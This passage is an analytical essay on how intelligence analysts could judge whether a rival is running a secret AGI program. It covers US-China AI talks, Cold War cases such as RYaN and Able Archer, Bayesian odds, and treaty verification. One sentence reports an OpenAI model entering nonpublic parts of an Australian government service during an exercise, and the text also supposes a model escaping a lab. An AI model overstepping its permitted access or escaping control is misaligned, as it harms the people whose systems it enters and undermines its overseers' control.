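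The two governments returned to the idea of a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump was less definite, and told Fox News that it was hard to put up guardrails while the two countries were competing.

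On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the talks left out chip controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal. Beijing accepted within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

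The two announcements differed slightly. The White House said the countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange by November. The Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue and put the exchange in November, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If Xi did agree, his government's statement did not mention it. An analyst who read only the American version would have overestimated how much the two sides had settled.

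The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent told a New York audience on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release. China's public summary didn't mention testing. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident, or what a government should do after an alert. In June an OpenAI model had entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. An official could not determine from anything published so far whether that was serious enough to report to Beijing.

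Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He then described a narrower rule, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A missile defense system that fires by itself would break the first rule but might not break the second. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military pledge would work. The two leaders are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in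 mid-December.

Neither side can currently check whether a human approved a strike chosen by the other's software, so the pledge is weak evidence of either side's intentions. A Chinese analyst could learn more from the Commerce Department's decision, three days before the meeting, to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers. That decision cost American companies sales, so it is better evidence of what the administration wants than the friendly remarks in Shenzhen.

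The incident channel could become more informative than the pledge. If Beijing told Washington within two days that a model had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, Americans would learn that the laboratory had noticed, that it had told the government, and that the government was willing to admit it. The admission would be believable because it would be embarrassing, and Washington could compare it with its own evidence. Former officials made a broader argument to the South China Morning Post, that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably expect to learn the same about the United States.

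Silence on the channel would be much harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had happened, that the laboratory hadn't noticed, or that officials had decided not to call. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after the embassy bombing in 1999. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the two countries could easily set up an alert system but might not use it well. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before they need to. Regular use would also give analysts a normal pattern to compare a silence with.

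### Scientists talking to scientists

Scientists from rival countries have often talked when their governments wouldn't. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought Soviet and Western physicists together to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, persuaded the Soviet Academy of Sciences to let American seismologists put instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Soviet government had suspended its tests, and the instruments could have detected a secret one. By allowing them, the Soviets sent a costly signal of a kind the two governments had not managed to arrange between themselves.

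Visiting scientists can also be misled. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to Moscow in 1986 to ask about the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths. Officials gave him a prepared account that blamed infected meat, and he came back thinking it was plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to Sverdlovsk, and this time he could choose whom to interview. The team spoke with victims' families and showed in 1994 that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory on a single day.

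A staged visit can still reveal something real if the host wants to show it off. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall of about 2,000 modern centrifuges at Yongbyon because it wanted Washington to know about them. Foreign analysts using satellite imagery hadn't identified the hall. Visits arranged by the host are therefore better evidence of what it has than of what it lacks. If a Chinese company shows foreigners an impressive safety team, the team probably exists, but the tour can't establish that the company has no secret military project.

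The best-known unofficial meetings on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which started in Britain in 2023. At a session in Beijing in March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China agreed that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval. The statement showed that some of China's most senior computer scientists worry about losing control of AI, and Yao has access to officials. But the signatories don't run Alibaba or command the army, and the Chinese participants may have had to consider how their government would read the text. What outsiders learn from these meetings depends heavily on whom they meet, as it did for the visitors to Shanghai who came home with opposite views of Chinese safety work.

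### Travel limits

Some of the people worth meeting can no longer travel freely. On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had extended their limits on foreign travel by leading AI specialists to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now needed permission even for short trips. The limits had applied to staff of private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. Two weeks before that report, Beijing had introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

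The travel limits are weak evidence of a secret program. Bloomberg's sources linked them to a fear of losing technology and talent, which grew after Meta bought the Chinese startup Manus for $2 billion and Beijing made it undo the purchase. A government would do much the same whether it was protecting commercial secrets or military ones. Because of the limits, an analyst can also no longer learn much from a famous researcher's absence from a foreign conference.

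Travel restrictions also make defections less likely. Pasechnik defected on a business trip, and Alibek brought his family with him. Either would be very difficult for an executive who needs permission to travel and whose children need it too.

American policy has also reduced contact, through visa restrictions and security reviews. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, predicted that elite founders would still find ways to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers would move less. Li expects the "tacit layer", the practical knowledge that people carry and seldom write down, to stop moving. That includes knowing which safety rules a laboratory's engineers actually follow. Foreigners can still go to Shanghai or Shenzhen to ask, but their hosts there have more say over whom they meet.

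## Combining evidence into a warning

Hosts choose what visitors see, and a defector may care more about asylum than accuracy, so analysts need a second kind of evidence to check human reports. During the missile gap, American agencies could compare Oleg Penkovsky's reports with photographs from the Corona satellites. Penkovsky could not affect the photographs, so the agencies could use each source to check the other.

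### Which source answers which question

If a satellite photographs a large new hall with dense cooling in northern China, analysts can estimate how much computing power the hall supports, which rules out some purposes. A hall with about 5,000 H100-equivalents, for example, can't on its own train a model that needs 100,000. The images also help analysts choose which of China's thousand or more data centers to examine more closely.

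Public documents then suggest what the hall could be for. A cloud company's tender, a ministry's budget and a laboratory's job advertisements point to different explanations, and each explanation predicts something the others don't. If a cloud company is expanding, for example, ordinary customers should be able to rent the new servers. Human sources can help test that prediction, because a customer knows whether the company has servers to rent and a technician may know who gets them when there aren't enough. Sometimes the human source comes first, as when Pasechnik described the Soviet institutes that inspectors later visited.

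The best evidence to start with depends on the question. Budgets and instructions to officials are the best guide to what leaders want, and purchasing records are the best guide to what an army wants. To assess safety practice, analysts can test released models, but they need a source inside the laboratory to find out how it handles unreleased ones.

Evidence also goes out of date at different speeds. A building's location stays useful for years, but a chip count may be out of date within six months. A test covers one model, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. A five-year plan is a fair guide to priorities until the next one, though rules on a particular technology can change within a season, and a leader's intentions can change within hours. An engineer who left a laboratory last year can still explain who gave the orders there, but probably doesn't know what it is training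 now.

### A calculation from start to finish

Return to the analyst who put the chance of a crash AGI program, as opposed to commercial growth, at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Over the next year the analyst learns that:

- the country has more chips than expected, which is 1.33 times as likely under a crash program as under commercial growth;
- a leading research team has stopped publishing, which is 3 times as likely;
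- an engineer has given a credible account of a secret state project, which is 5 times as likely.

These three numbers are likelihood ratios, so the analyst multiplies the odds by each of them:

New odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 1.33 × 3 × 5 ≈ 2.2

Odds of 2.2 to 1 equal a probability of 2.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 69 percent. The estimate rises from 10 percent to 13 percent after the chip count, 31 percent after the silence and 69 percent after the engineer's account. The final estimate would be the same if the evidence arrived in a different order.

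These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often research teams go quiet for ordinary reasons, and the starting estimate is also a judgment. On the same evidence, an analyst who began at 2 percent would end at 29 percent, and one who began at 30 percent would end at 90 percent. Writing the numbers down at least lets the two analysts see that they disagree about the starting estimate and not the evidence.

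Suppose the analyst discovers that the government had ordered every laboratory to stop publishing on the subject. The team's silence is then no evidence either way, so the analyst removes the factor of 3. The odds fall to 0.74 to 1, or about 43 percent. Learning of this one rule, possibly announced in a ministry notice that nobody translated, moves the estimate from above 50 percent to below it.

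Multiplying is only correct if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted:

New odds = old odds × ratio for the chips × ratio for the silence, given the chips × ratio for the engineer's account, given the chips and the silence

If the engineer never saw the secret project and believes it exists because friends on the silent team stopped answering messages, the account is mostly the same evidence as the silence. Its likelihood ratio might then be 1.5 instead of 5, and the final estimate, with no secrecy rule, would be 40 percent instead of 69 percent.

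Analysts commonly count the same evidence twice because the connection between two pieces of evidence is often hard to see. Intelligence agencies hide the names of their sources, so two reports from one person can look like reports from two people. The hundred or so reports from one source, Curveball, had that effect. Journalists quote each other's anonymous officials, so one official can look like several. A higher chip count, a larger power bill and a new row of cooling towers can look like three separate findings, although they all reflect the same expansion.

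An analyst can guard against this by asking whether one ordinary event would have produced everything on the list. A company preparing to sell shares to the public might buy more chips, stop publishing its research and lose a few unhappy engineers who then talk about the company.

### Operation RYaN

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a warning system from hundreds of small indicators. In May 1981 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of KGB officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. Andropov announced an operation to detect a surprise attack in advance, called RYaN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

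Both men remembered June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. A historian later listed more than 80 signs of the coming invasion, but Stalin assumed that Hitler would issue an ultimatum first and would not fight on two fronts. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA, suggests that Stalin's successors reacted to his optimism by having RYaN look for signs that fitted the worst case.

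In February 1983 Moscow sent the KGB's London station a list of things to watch, including the places where officials made nuclear decisions, the amount of blood in blood banks, and the heads of churches and banks. Officers also counted lit windows in government offices at night and looked for the mass slaughter of cattle. By 1986 the catalogue had 292 indicators, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, which draws on the files of the Stasi, the East German security service. The indicators included full parking lots at the White House and officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls. The Stasi thought it could cover 226 of them, at least in part.

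Some of the indicators were sensible. KGB officers found and followed two presidential planes equipped for use during a nuclear war, and unusual activity around them would have been worth knowing about. Others rested on mistakes about Western life. Moscow expected blood banks to pay donors more on the eve of war, but British blood banks don't pay donors.

The Soviet Union had made a subtler mistake before the German invasion. Its intelligence officers monitored mutton prices in occupied Europe, because an army preparing for a Russian winter would need sheepskin coats, and slaughtering the sheep would lower the price of mutton. But Hitler expected to win by autumn and did not prepare for winter. An indicator can fail because the other side's plan differs from the one the analyst imagined. Similarly, a government that thought it could reach AGI with a better algorithm might not buy many more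 chips.

The reporting rules made matters worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, said officers had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it. Headquarters received the alarming reports it had asked for, became more worried and asked for more. Gordievsky called this a "vicious circle". Under such a rule, reports lose nearly all their value as evidence. If an officer would send an alarming report 95 percent of the time when an attack was coming and 90 percent of the time when it wasn't, the report's likelihood ratio is 1.06.

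Long checklists also invite double counting. Thirty indicators with a ratio of only 1.2 each, if counted separately, would multiply the odds by 237 and raise a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack to 19 percent. A single military exercise could easily set off all thirty, because armies hold exercises to practice going to war. An AI checklist of rising power use, late nights at the office, canceled conference talks and tighter security would have the same weakness, since a laboratory about to launch a product might show all four.

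Some of the people who ran RYaN saw the problem. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, that the indicators needed to be more precise and that the services had to avoid being deceived by them. Wolf wrote afterward that they had to keep checking whether developments really amounted to a crisis. But KGB stations were still sending reports every two weeks when the operation ended in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

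### What happened during Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Relations were already bad because Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes. Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe, wrongly, that American bases had gone on alert. One of several explanations it offered was that the countdown to a nuclear attack had begun.

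The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who review intelligence for the White House, concluded in 1990 that the danger had been real. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the board's report. The board found that the Soviets had flown more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, grounded most other military aircraft for a week, and used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them. It wrote that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to raise the readiness of his own side's forces. The board thought this decision was right but lucky, because nobody had told Perroots what the signs might mean.

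In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles rejects the claim that Able Archer nearly caused a war. The evidence for it comes mainly from Gordievsky's memory. Several books repeat his account, so they count as one source. In the East German and Czechoslovak archives, Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, meant to feed a computer system that didn't yet work well. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had not been made. Soviet observers had also watched earlier Able Archer exercises and knew what they were for.

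Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) support Gordievsky's description of RYaN and show that worries about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. They are consistent with much of what Miles found, since Soviet leaders could fear war in general without mistaking this exercise for an attack. The grounded aircraft and moved weapons are the best evidence of alarm about the exercise itself, and they don't depend on Gordievsky. But the alert covered only selected units, and according to an American assessment that Fischer cites, this suggested that Moscow did not really expect an attack. Historians still have no access to the KGB's November 1983 reports, so the lack of a document showing panic is weak evidence that nobody panicked.

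American analysts also made a mistake in May 1984, when they judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, even though they noted that nobody had compared in detail what the two sides' forces had been doing at the same time. The US Navy had been practicing attacks on Soviet submarines, and American aircraft had been probing Soviet defenses. An analyst who leaves out such actions by their own side can mistake a rival's reactions for its plans.

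American and British intelligence had seen parts of the alert, but Gordievsky's reports suggested the reason for it. The White House first dismissed the reports as Soviet scare tactics. After reading a longer account in early 1984, President Reagan said he didn't see how Soviet leaders could believe such a thing, but it was "something to think about".

### What each mistake costs

Whether 43 or 69 percent is enough to act on depends on the action. Let F be the harm a government does by acting on a false alarm, and M the harm that acting would prevent if the program is real. Acting is better on average when

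probability of the program > F ÷ (F + M)

Repairing security flaws in hospital software does little harm if the alarm is false. If leaving them unrepaired when the threat is real would be 20 times as bad, a government should make the repairs whenever the probability of a real threat is above about 5 percent. Strict new export controls might do as much harm if the alarm is false as they prevent if it is real, which puts the threshold at 50 percent. If bombing a data center over a false alarm would be ten times as bad as failing to stop a real program, the threshold is 91 percent.

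The analyst's 69 percent would justify both the repairs and the export controls, while 43 percent would justify only the repairs. Counting the silence as evidence, when a secrecy rule already explained it, would have led the government to impose controls it should not have. Both figures are far too low to justify an attack.

The harms from missing a program and from raising a false alarm are as uncertain as the probabilities. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable price. If that is right, missing a program would be less disastrous than many people in Washington assume, and the thresholds for a warning should be higher. Judging each warning separately also leaves out some of the harm from false alarms, because officials who have heard several may ignore a correct warning.

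In August 2026 a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommended that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes has said the options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers. He also wants agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to strike data centers over what somebody might do with them, and warned of war between two nuclear powers.

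It helps to decide in advance what evidence each step would require, because leaders in a crisis are likely to accept whatever evidence they have. But a rehearsal carries the same risk as Able Archer. If Chinese intelligence learned that American officials were practicing an attack on Chinese data centers, it would have strong evidence of hostile intent and little way to tell practice from preparation. Washington could reduce that risk by announcing the exercise beforehand and leaving the actual military commands out of it. One of the teams could also play Chinese analysts who find out about the exercise halfway through. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises that could serve as a model, in which participants face an AGI crisis and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion.

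A rival might also miss a program entirely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would probably notice in time if American laboratories took months or years to cover the final stretch to artificial superintelligence, because the trend would be visible. A sudden improvement in algorithms could catch China unprepared. IAPS considers such a jump unlikely, since progress has been fairly steady, but it would be the hardest kind of advance to detect by satellite.

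### What an agreement would add

If two governments had promised to list all their large sites, discovering an unlisted data center would be evidence of cheating, which it would not be without such an agreement. Suppose an analyst finds a 50-megawatt hall that a government left off its list, and thinks this had a 20 percent chance of happening if the government was cheating and a 1 percent chance if it was honest. The discovery is then 20 times as likely under cheating as under honesty, which makes it as strong as the extra chips, the silence and the engineer's account combined. Even false declarations are useful, because inspectors can find evidence that contradicts them.

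Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to make sure none left. Governments could start this almost immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Tamper-proof devices that report a chip's location or activity would be less intrusive, but most need years of development. Scher and Thiergart's main technical worry is that a government could spread one training run over many modest sites, so inspectors would have to watch small data centers as well as large ones.

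*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of checks on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues think a cheater could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. Governments could use the human layers soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work.

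The RAND paper calls the six layers largely independent. The technical layers may be, but the human ones are less so. A government that frightens its engineers' families makes whistleblowing, honest interviews and recruitment by foreign spies all less likely, so an inspector who finds nothing through any of the three should not treat that as three separate pieces of reassuring evidence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that DeepSeek's R1 exceeded about fourfold, and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. If a third of their peak speed went into useful training, 16 H100s would reach the approval threshold in about three weeks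 and the ban threshold in about six years, so the rule would leave hobbyists and small firms alone while making a secret large run very slow.

The draft treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and that ban would be much harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That much hardware fits in one server, which the treaty would let anyone own without monitoring. The sites that satellites reliably find are more than a thousand times larger. The research may leave behind only computer files and the memories of a few people.

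Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to be sure an idea works, and inspectors would have a better chance of noticing. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for inspectors to keep in touch with. This contact will help less as AI systems do more of the research, because a government can copy a system as often as it likes without any researcher dropping out of public view. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to help break an agreement. They think this is feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely hard for much more capable ones.

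For now, most of the promising ways to check research involve people. Scher lists 28 mechanisms and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no government has ever done so, perhaps because the demand amounts to a public accusation. Routine inspections don't imply an accusation, so an AI agreement would probably get more use out of them.

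Three of these four studies come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt superintelligence development, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than three. RAND's researchers, working separately, also concluded that human sources are ready before the technology is. Neither group has tested its proposals on a government that was trying to cheat.

### Observations that should change an estimate

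The observations below would change an analyst's estimate of how likely a crash program is, whether the analyst works in Washington or Beijing. The last column gives an innocent explanation for each observation that should raise the estimate, and explains how a country with a secret program could produce each observation that should lower it.

| Observation | Estimate of a crash program | What else could explain it |
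|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies turn customers away and give most of their servers to one laboratory | Up sharply | The laboratory signed a large commercial contract during a chip shortage |
| Top researchers from several competing laboratories go quiet while their colleagues keep publishing | Up | They left together to start a company |
| An insider names a site, and satellite images later confirm an unpublished detail about it | Up sharply | The site is real, but the insider is guessing about its purpose |
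| Soldiers start guarding a commercial data center | Up slightly | The owner fears theft or sabotage |
| Inspectors find a large site that a government failed to declare | Up sharply | A local office made a mistake in the paperwork |
| Companies keep publishing the weights of their strongest known models | Down slightly | The state project uses a better model that nobody has announced |
| Large data centers advertise spare capacity at falling prices | Down | The spare chips are old, and the new ones are elsewhere |
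| A laboratory lets foreign evaluators choose which rooms to enter and whom to interview | Down | The secret work is at another organization |
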